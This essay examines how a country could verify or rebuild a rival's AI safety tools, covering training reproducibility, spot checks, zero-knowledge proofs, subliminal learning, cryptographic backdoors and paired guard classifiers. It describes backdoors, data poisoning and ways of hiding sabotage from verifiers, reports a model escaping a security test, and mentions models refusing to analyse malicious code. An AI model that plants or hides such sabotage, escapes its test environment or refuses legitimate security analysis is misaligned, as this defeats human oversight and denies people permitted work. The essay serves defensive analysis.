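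Gensyn's OPEN-1B has 1.6 billion weights and was trained on 400 billion tokens. Its software makes every type of chip add numbers in the same order and follow the same rounding rules. The company published a hash for each of the 80,957 training steps, so anyone can rerun a step on an NVIDIA GPU, an Apple computer or an ordinary processor and check that the result matches. Every random number comes from the seed 42, which programmers use so often that it is hard to suspect Gensyn of picking it for a hidden purpose.

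Training used 48 GPUs for almost 28 days. Based on the published step times, repeating the 100 steps between two checkpoints would take one of those GPUs about 37 hours at the original speed. Gensyn's software ran five to seven times slower than optimised PyTorch. The model also scored lower than a comparable OLMo model, averaging 25.4 against 31.9, though it was trained on only a tenth as much text.

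If A's proprietary arithmetic library contained a trick and B used the same library for the rerun, both would get the same sabotaged weights, much as two builds with Thompson's compiler would match. B would therefore want to read the library's source or write its own version. Before training, A would also have to choose software that makes the run repeatable, because it can't make an ordinary run repeatable afterwards.

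Rhyner and colleagues offer a method that needs less computation. If a computer has enough digits to hold a sum exactly, it doesn't round, and the order of the additions doesn't affect the result. In their 4-bit format, this was true of 99.2 percent of the results in one test. Their software checks whether it can guarantee an exact result and, if not, recalculates more carefully. It produced identical weights on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs after 200 steps. On AMD, the weights were also identical when the researchers changed the number of GPUs during training.

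With larger inputs, the guarantee made each step take 12 to 60 percent longer. That is much less than Gensyn's slowdown, but the experiments used at most four GPUs, and a real run takes far more than 200 steps. Nobody appears to have shown that the method works on Huawei's chips.

Safety training adds another difficulty because it often uses reinforcement learning, so B has to reproduce exactly the answers the model wrote during training, as well as the training steps. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes software that got identical answers from Qwen3-8B in 1,000 repeated runs, with a slowdown of about 61.5 percent. Another team reduced the slowdown to about 34 percent and then extended the approach to reinforcement learning. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports identical results across three generations of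 NVIDIA GPUs, but only for a model's linear layers, which do most of the multiplication.

### Checking part of a run

A full rerun costs at least as much as the original training, so researchers have looked for ways to check only a sample of the training. Jia and colleagues proposed an influential method in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021). The developer saves the weights at regular intervals, along with the settings and a record of the data used in between. A verifier starts from one saved copy, repeats the training up to the next, and checks that the result is close enough to that next copy.

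The training record was meant to let a developer prove that it had trained a model, for example in a dispute over a stolen one. Forging the record was supposed to take more computation than training. But *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) cites two later teams that found ways to produce false proofs with little computation. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) describes a weakness that is more worrying for B. A developer can replace some of the data in the record with other data that would have changed the weights in almost the same way. In principle, A could train on poisoned examples and record harmless ones.

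Choi and colleagues tried to verify the training data itself. For a short time after training on a text, a model remembers it unusually well, so a verifier can test whether a checkpoint remembers the text that A says came just before it. Their methods caught every attack on proof-of-learning known at the time. Donaghy and colleagues object that such methods give only probable answers and could miss the few documents needed for a backdoor.

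Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, developed the idea of rerunning a sample. The developer divides the run into segments and publishes a hash that commits it to the start and end of each one. The verifier then repeats randomly chosen segments. If a fraction s of all segments is false and the verifier checks k segments, a cheat has at most about a (1 − s)ᵏ chance of escaping detection.

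The tests used small networks with up to 500,000 weights. When the developer had faked the last 10 percent of a run and the verifier checked ten segments, between 31 and 49 percent of the fakes passed, depending on the type of network. The formula predicts at most 35 percent. Most of the excess was due to chance in which segments were picked, but one fake passed because the tolerance was too loose. For some image classifiers, the verifier had to allow an error as large as 84 percent of the distance the weights moved during a segment. Sabotage that changed the weights only slightly could easily fall within that tolerance.

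A must commit to the whole run before it knows which segments B will check. B must also confirm that each segment starts with the final weights of the previous one, and that the last segment ends with the supplied model. Otherwise A could let B check an honest run and then deliver a different model. Nguyen and colleagues point out that their protocol does not yet include this comparison.

Governments might use the same technique to check compliance with an arms-control agreement on AI. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that inspectors rerun parts of a declared training run in a data centre that both sides trust, so that secrets don't leak. It rates this as moderately feasible and one to five years away.

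### What a spot check would catch

Take a model the size of the smaller Apertus, with 8 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of training text. Training needs about six operations per weight for each token, so the total is

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations.

A GPU that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need 500,000 hours to repeat the whole run, which would cost $1 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour. A government could afford that for a model it planned to use widely. The cost would be several times higher with software as slow as Gensyn's, and a leading model might need a hundred times as much computing.

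Suppose B divides the run into 1,000 equal segments and repeats 10 of them, chosen at random. This takes 5,000 GPU-hours, or 1 percent of the full cost. If A falsified a single segment, B has a 1 percent chance of choosing it. If A falsified m segments, the chance that B finds at least one is about

1 − (1 − m/1,000)¹⁰.

The table also shows what B would gain by checking 100 segments. It assumes that honest segments match exactly when repeated, so B recognises any false segment it checks.

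| Segments A falsified | Chance of detection with 10 checked (5,000 GPU-hours) | Chance of detection with 100 checked (50,000 GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 10 | 10% | 65% |
| 50 | 40% | 99.6% |
| 100 | 65% | More than 99.9% |
| 260 | 95% | More than 99.9% |

Spot checks are good at exposing a supplier that invented a large part of its training record but poor at finding a backdoor, because A may need to falsify very little. One segment contains 15 billion tokens, ample room for a few hundred poisoned documents. To have a 95 percent chance of catching a single false segment, B would have to repeat 950 of the 1,000 segments, which takes nearly as much computation as a full rerun.

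B should always repeat the last few segments and all of the safety training, and choose only the others at random. A's best place for poison is near the end, where little clean training follows to weaken it. A could still poison an earlier segment, but the backdoor would then have to survive all the later training.

Several countries could also share the work. Donaghy and colleagues suggest having many independent auditors each check a few steps so that together they cover the whole run. If one of them reports a mismatch, B can repeat that segment to confirm it. But if an auditor falsely reports a match, B won't know unless it checks that segment itself, so it should give the segments it worries about most to countries it trusts, or check them at home.

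For these checks, A would have to store about 80 terabytes of checkpoints, at about 80 gigabytes each, if it saved the weights and optimiser state as Gensyn did. This storage would cost little compared with the training. A is more likely to object to showing B its training data.

### Proofs that keep the data secret

With a zero-knowledge proof, A could convince B that it had done a calculation correctly without revealing the data or the weights. A commits to both in a form that hides them, then proves that each training step followed the declared rules. B can check the proof quickly, but producing it takes A far more computing than the training does.

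Early proofs of training covered simple statistical models. *zkDL* (2023) reports proving one training step for a network with 10 million weights in less than a second. Liang, Guo and colleagues report in *zkLLMPoT* (2026) that Kaizen, a 2024 system that combines the proofs of many steps into one compact proof, took about 15 minutes per step on an image-recognition network. They consider current techniques impractical for proving every step of training a large language model.

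*zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) handled models with 13 billion weights by proving a much smaller job, LoRA fine-tuning, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of additional ones. For one 13-billion-weight model, a single step on a single example took about 4 minutes to prove, plus 9 minutes to prepare the commitments. The verifier needed less than 4 seconds. At that rate, 10,000 examples would take one GPU about three months. A government might pay for this to verify a short round of safety training, but the proof would not cover how A trained the original model.

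Liang and colleagues also handle models of up to 13 billion weights, but their system proves a test result rather than a training run, despite its name. The developer commits to its weights, the auditor then chooses the test questions, and the developer proves how the committed model scored on them. Proving the main operations for the largest model took 131 seconds. This could help B test a model whose weights A refuses to release, since A could not swap in a safer model after seeing the questions. The test would still miss a backdoor if none of the questions contained its trigger.

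No published system appears to have proved the complete training of a large language model. Even if one did, B could not search the training text for poison, because A would keep that text secret. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a partial remedy called ZkAudit, which lets an auditor request calculations on the hidden data and receive proven answers. For instance, B could ask how many documents contain a certain phrase, but it would first have to guess which phrase A had used.

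## Rebuilding a published method independently

B does not need to search A's training text if it uses none of it. If A has published a safety method, B's engineers can read the paper, write their own program and train their own model without opening any of A's files. This independent re-derivation takes longer than installing a finished product but removes many opportunities for sabotage.

### What rebuilding removes

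Most of the sabotage in the earlier examples depends on something that A made and B runs. Malware needs a program or a model file, a backdoor needs weights, and Thompson's trick needs a compiler. When B rebuilds a method itself, it takes none of these from A, and A can't send a harmful update to a program that B wrote. B's engineers also learn the method well enough to maintain it, so A gains little by withdrawing its support.

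A can still do harm through the paper itself, by leaving out a situation in which the method fails. The results may also be misleading, for example if A tried the method on twenty models and reported only the six on which it worked. A may recommend a setting because it leaves a weakness, without explaining the choice. Some methods also need training examples written by another model, and if B gets those from A, it is again relying on A's material.

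### How B would rebuild a method

1. B's engineers write the code from the paper. If A has published code too, they don't look at it until their own version works, because they might copy a flaw without noticing.
2. They use B's own data and a base model that B trained.
3. They repeat A's main experiment, having decided beforehand how large an effect would count as confirming A's claim.
4. They test the method in conditions that A did not report, such as other languages, longer conversations, or an agent that uses tools.
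5. They investigate every difference between their results and A's until somebody can explain it.

For *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) needed models that had started training from different random weights. A public collection called PolyPythia was labelled as including some, but the researchers found that these models had not used different starting seeds, so they retrained two models themselves. Nobody suspects sabotage, but anyone who trusted the label could have drawn a false conclusion from a sound experiment.

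B may get a different score because its model is smaller or has less training data, so a different score is not suspicious in itself. B should worry more if the method works under the exact conditions A reported but fails when B changes a detail that shouldn't matter.

### Constitutional Classifiers as an example

Suppose A is the United States, B is China, and the method comes from Anthropic's paper *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). The method trains guard classifiers to stop jailbreaks, which are requests worded to make a model give an answer it should refuse.

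The developer begins with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the guard should block and allow. For chemical weapons, the blocked topics include purifying restricted chemicals, and the allowed topics include school chemistry. A helpful-only model, which has not been trained to refuse, then writes requests on these topics, along with harmful and harmless answers. Other programs translate the examples, rephrase them or rewrite them as jailbreaks. Finally, the developer trains one classifier to read users' requests and another to read the main model's answers.

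After each token is generated, the second classifier estimates the chance that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system cuts the answer off if the estimate passes a threshold. Training penalizes the classifier for a wrong estimate at every token and adds a second penalty, multiplied by a weight λ, for predicting the next word badly.

Anthropic tested a prototype by inviting 405 people to attack it, about 183 of whom actively participated. They tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 for a successful report. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the participants spent 4,720 hours trying. None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model gave. However, the prototype would have refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic. A later version,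 trained to block chemical-weapons information, raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7 percent more computation. With this version, the system blocked more than 95 percent of a new set of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14 percent without it.

Anthropic explains the method in enough detail for a competent team to attempt it, and includes a list of tips that other developers might miss. But it says it left out some details for security, and it has not released the classifiers' weights.

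| Part of the method | What Anthropic discloses | What B must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Constitution | A full example for chemical weapons | Its own list, covering the dangers it cares about |
| Generated examples | The order of the steps and the kinds of disguise | A helpful-only model and its own collection of jailbreaks |
| Harmless examples | That a large pool reduces false alarms | The pool itself |
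| Training | The penalties, and how the developer changes them during training | A base model, code and computers |
| Thresholds | The rule for choosing them | Its own traffic to test them on |
| Attack testing | How Anthropic recruited, paid and graded the attackers | Attackers, questions and a grading system |

The helpful-only model matters most for security. It writes the training examples, so B would gain little by rebuilding everything else if it still borrowed this model from Anthropic. B's own version would also be dangerous if left unsecured, because it would answer any request.

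B's chemists can read the constitution and dispute its rules. They would closely check the permitted list, where a saboteur might include a harmless-sounding technique that is a step in making a weapon. But they should probably write their own list first, for the same reason that B's specialists should list dangers before reading A's test questions.

The published results deserve the same caution. Attackers got a useful answer to the hardest of the ten questions in only four reports, and to the easiest in more than 30, so a supplier could make its results look better by choosing ten hard questions. Sharma and colleagues also found that the best attackers mostly exploited the grading system by producing long answers that touched on enough topics to score points. B would need different questions and a different grader, or it might reproduce both Anthropic's scores and their faults.

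Outsiders have tested Anthropic's own versions of the system by attacking them. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which describes a successor, thanks the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI and the research group FAR.AI for such attacks. These tests are weaker evidence about the method than a rebuild would be, because a guard built by another team, with another base model and other data, might turn out better or worse. The known costs are also Anthropic's. It paid the attackers $95,000 in total, a small sum for a government, but that figure excludes staff and computing.

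### How far Open-R1 got

Open-R1 is the best-known American and European attempt to rebuild a Chinese training method. In January 2025, DeepSeek published the weights of its reasoning model R1 and a paper on how it had trained the model, but not the training data or code. Hugging Face started Open-R1 as a public project to fill in the missing parts. R1 is not a safety tool, but rebuilding one from a rival's paper poses the same problem.

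*Open R1* (2025), the project's page, sets out three steps. The volunteers would first copy R1's reasoning into a smaller model, then repeat DeepSeek's reinforcement learning, and finally put a base model through the whole training sequence. On 26 May 2025, after about four months, they announced that they had finished the first step. A year later, that was still the latest item in the project's news.

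The first step succeeded, producing a model with 7 billion weights that matched the reasoning ability of a similar model from DeepSeek. The scores differed slightly, and Hugging Face's *OpenR1 Distill 7B* suggests an ordinary explanation, that the two teams sampled different numbers of answers per question. One of the tests has only 30 problems, so each problem is worth 3.3 points. B should expect to find such discrepancies often and should still track them down.

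But the result still depended on the supplier. R1 generated the 350,000 worked solutions in the training data, and the model started from a modified version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B, according to Featherless' *OpenR1-Distill-7B* (2025). An American official who feared a backdoor in DeepSeek's weights would be only partly reassured by a model trained on DeepSeek's answers and built on Alibaba's weights. Completing the harder steps would have provided better evidence. The project's failure to complete them doesn't show that they are impossible, since a volunteer project can run out of time or interest.

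### Subliminal learning

There is reason to worry about the 350,000 worked solutions, even though anyone can read them. In "Subliminal Learning", released in 2025 and published in *Nature* in April 2026, Alex Cloud and colleagues showed that one model can pass a trait to another through data that has nothing to do with the trait.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the simple design. The researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love a certain animal, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard replies that contain anything except numbers and separators, or that have the wrong format. They train a "student" model on the remaining lists, without the instruction about the animal, and then ask it to name its favourite animal.

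In the best-known case the animal was an owl. MeteoWeb's *L'intelligenza artificiale e il contagio invisibile* (2026) reports that the student named it more than 60 percent of the time, up from 12 percent before the training. When Cloud's team used teachers that gave harmful answers, the students became harmful too, even though the team had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. One student advised a user with marital problems to murder her husband in his sleep, and *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'* (Hughes, 2026) took its headline from that answer. Traits also passed through computer code and worked answers to maths problems.

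The trait did not generally pass when teacher and student came from different base models. It also did not pass when the researchers showed the student the teacher's output without training the student on it, according to DonanımHaber's *Yapay zekâ eğitiminde "bulaşı" sorunu*. Cloud's team offered a mathematical explanation for why the base model matters. If two models start from the same weights and one then shifts slightly in some direction, training the other to imitate any of its outputs tends to shift it in the same direction, so a student trained on the teacher's numbers also picks up its love of owls.

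This was fairly reassuring for two rivals with separate base models. Later work has made it less so, though researchers disagree about how robust the effect is.

Nief and colleagues think the effect is fragile. It appeared when they trained students with LoRA, which adds a small set of weights and trains only those, but disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the wording around the conversation. In one test, a student answered "wolf" 50.4 percent of the time when the opening instruction was the same as in training, and 19.9 percent when the instruction named another company's model. Without training, the figure was 8.9 percent. A tester who changed only that one sentence might have concluded that there was almost no effect.

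Tang and colleagues disagree about LoRA, because they got the effect while training all the weights. They also found some transfer between models with nothing obvious in common. They trained many students on numbers from biased teachers and counted how many ended up with a stronger preference than all the control students, which had learned from unbiased teachers.

| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students |
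|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, training text in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

A shared base model therefore helps a lot but isn't strictly necessary. Most of these models had only 160 million weights, and the strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after training so long that the students got worse at ordinary language. Still, the signal can be crude. When Tang and colleagues kept only the frequency of each number and drew the numbers at random, between 40 and 92 percent of the effect remained in the Pythia models.

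The researchers got more consistent transfer when the teacher supplied its probabilities for every possible next token. The student wrote its own text, and they removed any that mentioned the animal. The student still picked up the teacher's preference in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. Developers increasingly train models this way, and a recipient who accepted these probabilities from a rival would let the rival directly influence the model's weights.

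Ordinary prose can also carry a trait. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), student models learned from a biased model's paraphrases, which kept the meaning of the original text. The students' preference for dolphins rose by about 19 points when the text was on unrelated subjects, and by 18 when it contradicted the preference. The student and the biased model shared a base model, but Tang and colleagues cite two other teams that passed preferences between model families through filtered text.

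A saboteur may not need to generate any data. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) lists another route, which is to select examples from an existing preference dataset in a biased way. Every example could be genuine, and B would find nothing wrong with any of them.

### A rule for supplied data and labels

These findings support a fairly strict rule that B should not train a model on text, labels, scores or selections that A's models have produced, however harmless they look. Reading or filtering the data doesn't make it safe, because the trait need not appear in the data's meaning. The rule matters more now that American agencies have advised companies to alter the answers they give suspected copiers.

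B may use the same material for testing. Bad test questions can give B a misleading score, but they can't change the weights of B's model.

If B has no other source of training data, it can use Tang's method and train two students from its own base model, one on A's data and the other on similar data generated by B's own model. Any difference between the two students is worth investigating. But B would have to think of the right thing to measure, and a model's favourite animal is much easier to ask about than its willingness to ignore one kind of attack. B should treat the student trained on A's data with as much suspicion as a model that A had supplied.

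A small set of labels is less of a problem, because B's staff can relabel the same requests without seeing A's answers. They would use A's labels only to find disagreements, and train on their own labels. Relabeling 100,000 requests would be a large job, and B might do better to write its own requests from the start.

### The constants in Dual_EC_DRBG

Cryptographers have much longer experience of using published methods from people they don't trust. In their worst case, a method had a backdoor even though anyone could read and rebuild it.

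Encryption depends on random numbers, which computers produce with a formula. In 2006 NIST published a standard with several such formulas, including one called Dual_EC_DRBG. It uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, a kind of curve whose points can be added together. The standard gave the coordinates of both points, but two Microsoft researchers, Shumow and Ferguson, observed in a short talk in August 2007, *On the Possibility of a Back Door*, that it did not say where Q came from.

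The formula works like this. The computer keeps a secret number s. At each step it calculates

r = φ(sP),

where φ takes the first coordinate of a point. It gives out φ(rQ), without its first 16 bits, as the random number, and keeps φ(rP) as its next secret.

Some number e must exist for which eQ = P. Finding it from P and Q alone is practically impossible, but a person who created Q from P could easily know it. That person sees one random number and tries all 65,536 values of the missing bits, which gives a list of possible points rQ. Multiplying the right one by e gives

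e(rQ) = r(eQ) = rP,

and the first coordinate of rP is the next secret. From then on the attacker can predict every number the computer produces, including the keys it uses for encryption. Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG*, by a group of cryptographers, puts the output an attacker needs at 32 bytes. It adds that other people had noticed the problem earlier, and somebody had raised it in a standards meeting, but nobody had drawn public attention to it.

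Shumow and Ferguson proved that a backdoor was possible, but could not prove that anyone knew e. The possibility was enough for the cryptographer Bruce Schneier to advise readers, in *The Strange Story of Dual_EC_DRBG* (2007), not to use the formula under any circumstances. He also pointed out that it was slow and easy to replace. Yet the formula stayed in the standard and in commercial products for another six years. In 2013, news reports based on Edward Snowden's documents appeared to confirm that the NSA had designed it with a backdoor, as *Project Bullrun* recounts. The security company RSA, whose own toolkit had used the formula by default, warned developers off it only after those reports, according to *The Many Flaws of Dual_EC_DRBG* (2013).

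A careful Chinese team that wrote its own code from the standard and copied Q would still have built the NSA's backdoor into its program. The team could have avoided the backdoor by generating a new Q at random and keeping no record of how it did so. The standard allowed a new Q, but products needed the official points to get government certification.

A supplier that plants this kind of backdoor can't be sure that nobody else will use it. In 2015 the American company Juniper Networks found unauthorised code in its firewall software, and researchers established that an intruder had replaced Juniper's Q with another one. Whoever had made the new Q could then read traffic that the firewalls were supposed to protect.

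### Why allies resisted Simon and Speck

The NSA published two more ciphers in 2013, Simon and Speck, for small devices such as sensors. It then asked ISO, the international standards body, to adopt them. By this time the Dual_EC affair was public knowledge. *Distrustful U.S. allies force spy agency to back down in encryption fight* (Menn, 2017) reported that experts from Germany, Japan and Israel, all friendly to the United States, suspected the agency of promoting the ciphers because it knew how to break them. The NSA offered to drop all but the strongest versions.

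ISO's experts rejected the NSA's Simon and Speck ciphers in April 2018 after three and a half years of discussion, according to Ashur and Luykx in *An Account of the ISO/IEC Standardization of the Simon and Speck*. Nobody had found a backdoor in them. Chris Mitchell, a British delegate who supported the ciphers, noted that no one had broken them, but said that trust in American government participants was now "non-existent". NSA officials told Reuters they firmly believed the ciphers were secure. Tech Monitor mentions claims that the agency had refused to answer questions about its design choices. Schneier (2018), in *Two NSA Algorithms Rejected by the ISO*, doubted that the ciphers had backdoors.

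The delegates may well have rejected two sound ciphers. But they had alternatives, so they lost little by doing so, and the NSA could have strengthened its case by explaining its choices. A state would be harder to convince about a rival's AI safety method than the NSA's allies were about its ciphers.

Russia has had a similar problem. In 2017, Dunkelman, Luykx and Perrin noted in *A Statement on Standardization* that ISO was also considering Kuznyechik, a cipher they attribute to the FSB. Its designers had said they picked its main table by a random search. Perrin later found that the table had a mathematical structure far too regular to have arisen by chance. No one has published an attack that uses this structure, but the designers' account is hard to believe.

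### The DES tables

In the most famous case, suspicion of sabotage was wrong. In the 1970s, IBM designed the cipher that became the American Data Encryption Standard, or DES, which scrambles messages using eight tables of numbers. IBM consulted the NSA about the design, and neither would explain the choice of tables. Many academics concluded that the agency had weakened them.

Around 1990 two Israeli cryptographers, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, discovered a powerful way to attack ciphers by comparing how they encrypt pairs of similar messages. DES resisted the attack remarkably well, and would have been much weaker with random tables. In 1994 Don Coppersmith, one of IBM's designers, explained that IBM had known about the attack since 1974 and had chosen the tables to withstand it. IBM had kept this secret at the NSA's request, because explaining the choice would have revealed the attack.

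The NSA did weaken DES, but through its publicly known key length, not the tables that analysts spent years searching for a trick. The agency pressed for a short key, and IBM settled on 56 bits. Critics said at once that this was too short, and in 1998 a machine that cost less than $250,000 found a DES key in under three days by trying the possibilities.

A supplier can have a legitimate reason for not explaining a setting, and Anthropic may have had one for leaving out some details. B should still avoid copying an unexplained setting if it can choose another.

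### Settings that come from a public rule

Cryptographers now try to choose constants in a way that ensures the designer can't rig them. The 64 constants in SHA-256, a common formula for computing hashes, come from the cube roots of the first 64 prime numbers, and anyone can work them out with a good calculator. The NSA also designed SHA-256, but people worry much less about these constants than about Q because the agency did not choose the prime numbers.

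Such a rule helps less if the designer can pick it. Square roots, cube roots and the digits of π all sound innocent, and the designer can also choose where to start in the digits and how many to use. The cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein and colleagues showed that a designer with this freedom could search through plausible rules until one produced a curve with a weakness found in only one curve in a million. A simple rule that the designer announced before doing the work therefore gives more assurance than a clever one presented with the results.

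Several parts of a safety method can follow the same principle:

- Sharma and colleagues chose the thresholds for their later classifiers by a stated rule. They tried many combinations and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks without exceeding fixed limits on false alarms. B can apply the rule to its own classifiers and needn't copy any number from the paper.
- The list of forbidden chemicals could start from the schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which China and the United States have both joined.
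- A and B could agree on a large pool of test questions, and then use the numbers of a later public lottery to draw the ones that count.

Other settings, such as the weight λ, have no natural value, so B can try a range of values. If the method works about equally well across the range, A's choice hardly matters. If it works only at A's exact value, B needs to understand why before relying on it. No rule can produce the constitution as a whole, because deciding what counts as harmful takes judgement, but it is written in language that people can read.

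### Slow, costly and open to new mistakes

Experienced software managers will object that rebuilding costs more and produces a worse product. Cryptographers tell programmers not to write their own encryption, because beginners make mistakes that experts have already fixed. The same applies to safety methods. During Anthropic's test of its prototype, one attacker seemed to have beaten the classifiers completely. The cause was an error in the surrounding software, which let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. If Anthropic, which invented the method, could make that mistake, B's engineers could too.

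New mistakes that B makes while rebuilding the method are less dangerous than planted ones in one respect, because A doesn't know about them and hasn't arranged for them to stay hidden during B's tests. Ordinary testing has a fair chance of finding them, and B can improve the odds by having two teams build the method separately and comparing the results. If A publishes the faults it found in its own version, B can check for them without installing anything from A.

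The delay is harder to answer because B has no protection while its engineers work. Suppose that without a guard B has a 2 percent chance of a serious accident each month, and that rebuilding takes six months. The chance of an accident during the wait is 1 − 0.98⁶, or about 11 percent. Suppose also that A's finished guard would prevent these accidents but has a 5 percent chance of containing sabotage that would do as much damage as an accident. B would then be safer installing A's guard at once and replacing it later. If the monthly risk is only 0.5 percent, the chance of an accident during the wait falls to about 3 percent, and B should wait for its own version.

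The figures are invented, and B would have trouble estimating the real ones. But rebuilding is easiest to justify when B doesn't need the method urgently, or when the method takes little enough work to rebuild before the need arises. A country that already trains its own models may be able to rebuild a guard classifier in time. A country with no base model of its own would have to borrow one, and would then depend on its supplier.

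## Using and jointly building tools that cannot be fully checked

Country B may need A's guard before its own engineers can finish one, or it may have no base model to build on. It would then have to use a tool it still partly distrusts. B can limit the damage such a tool could do, and if the two countries build something together, they can arrange the work so that neither has to trust the other's equipment.

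### Isolation and limited authority

In the summer of 2026, an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a security test and into Hugging Face's systems. According to Hall, in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* (2026), the company first asked commercial American models to analyse the attack, but their safety restrictions made them refuse to analyse some of the malicious code, so it used a Chinese open-weight model instead. Nobody could fully check that model, but the job was fairly safe because engineers could compare its conclusions with the code. Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at Hugging Face, told Hall that safety depends increasingly on the whole system around a model, including the permissions it receives and the isolated environment it runs in.

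B could run A's guard on a machine that connects only to the chatbot it protects. B could also use a small program of its own to pass on the guard's label, such as "safe" or "unsafe", and discard any other output. A saboteur could then do little through the guard except make it give wrong labels.

B should also freeze the version it has tested and accept updates cautiously. It could run each new version beside the old one for a month, without letting the new one block or allow anything, and have people read the requests on which the two disagree. If the new version allows a kind of request that the old one blocked, B should find out why before switching. This would give B the control over updates that Kaspersky offered its critics, without relying on A to honour the arrangement.

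B should keep some material away from A's tools entirely. It could use A's guard on a public chatbot but only its own guard in weapons laboratories. It could also run A's evaluation code on models it has already released, and test its most capable unreleased models with its own code.

B also has to decide how much weight to give the results. When A's tool raises an alarm, it points to a particular request or answer, which B's experts can read and judge. A clean result gives them nothing to examine. B can therefore act on A's alarms once it has confirmed them, but it needs other grounds for declaring a system safe. A could exploit this rule by raising false alarms, perhaps to delay a rival's best model for months, but B would eventually notice that its experts kept finding nothing wrong.

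### Two guards instead of one

Suppose A's guard misses 5 percent of harmful requests and B's own guard misses 10 percent. B runs both and blocks a request if either one flags it, so a harmful request gets through only if both miss it. If their errors are independent, meaning that a miss by one guard makes a miss by the other no more likely, the pair misses

0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, or 0.5 percent.

Suppose A's guard has a backdoor and allows every request that contains a trigger. The trigger does not affect B's guard, which still catches 90 percent of these requests, so the pair misses 10 percent. For these requests, B is no better or worse off than with its own guard alone.

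Blocking every request that either guard flags causes more false alarms. If A's guard wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless requests and B's flags 2 percent, together they block 1 − 0.99 × 0.98, or about 3 percent of harmless requests. B could avoid most false alarms by blocking only the requests that both guards flag, but A's guard could then let any request through by not flagging it.

| Rule | Harmful requests missed | Harmful requests with the trigger missed | Harmless requests blocked |
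|---|---|---|---|
| A's guard alone | 5% | 100% | 1% |
| B's guard alone | 10% | 10% | 2% |
| Block if either guard flags it | 0.5% | 10% | 2.98% |
| Block only if both guards flag it | 14.5% | 100% | 0.02% |

On a service with a million requests a day, 1,000 of them harmful, blocking every request that either guard flags would stop 995 harmful requests and nearly 30,000 harmless ones. Few users would tolerate that for long. B could instead send flagged requests to a larger, slower model of its own for a second check, which would take some extra computing.

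The 10 percent figure also holds only if requests with the trigger are otherwise typical. A real attacker would probably add the trigger to a request already worded to get past B's guard. If A had been able to study B's guard, most such requests might succeed. B should therefore keep its guard's weights and test results secret.

B might try to find the backdoor by examining requests that its own guard flags but A's allows. In this example there would be about 20,000 of these on an ordinary day, nearly all false alarms. An attacker who sent 100 triggered requests would add only 90 more, which would be easy to overlook unless they had something obvious in common.

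### Programs that fail together

The 0.5 percent figure depends on the guards making independent errors. Engineers have long made the same assumption about N-version programming, in which several teams each write a program from the same specification and the computer accepts the majority answer. With only two programs, a disagreement can serve as a warning. Swedish railways used a pair of programs to control signals and turned the lights red if the results differed.

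In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities, working separately, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 tests before the researchers accepted it. They then ran every version on a million more cases and compared the answers with those of a well-tested reference program.

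Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the worst was right 99 percent of the time. But in 1,255 cases, at least two programs failed together. If the programs had failed independently, at their individual rates, there would have been only about 126 such cases. In two cases, eight programs failed together.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, a program could test whether three points lay on a straight line by checking the angle between them, which is either 0 or 180 degrees if they do. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. These students had found the same part of the problem difficult, even though they had not copied from each other and the specification was clear.

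Knight and Leveson warned that their result came from one small program and might not apply to others. They concluded that N-version programming might be less reliable than the theory predicted, not that it was useless. Some supporters of the method attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify the assumption of independence at the very high reliability needed where lives are at stake.

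The question matters again because language models have made programs easier to write. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that people have started using these models to produce many versions from one specification. But language models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues examined more than 350 models. On one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Larger and more accurate models had strongly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), by Goel and colleagues, also found that models' mistakes are becoming more similar as the models improve, and that judge models favour models that resemble them.

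Neither study was about guard classifiers, but guards are language models too, and their developers often use the same public text. If two guards both learned from text with little Taiwanese slang, both would probably miss abuse written in it. Suppose B's guard misses half of the requests that A's guard misses, instead of a tenth. The pair would then miss 2.5 percent of harmful requests, five times as many as in the simple calculation.

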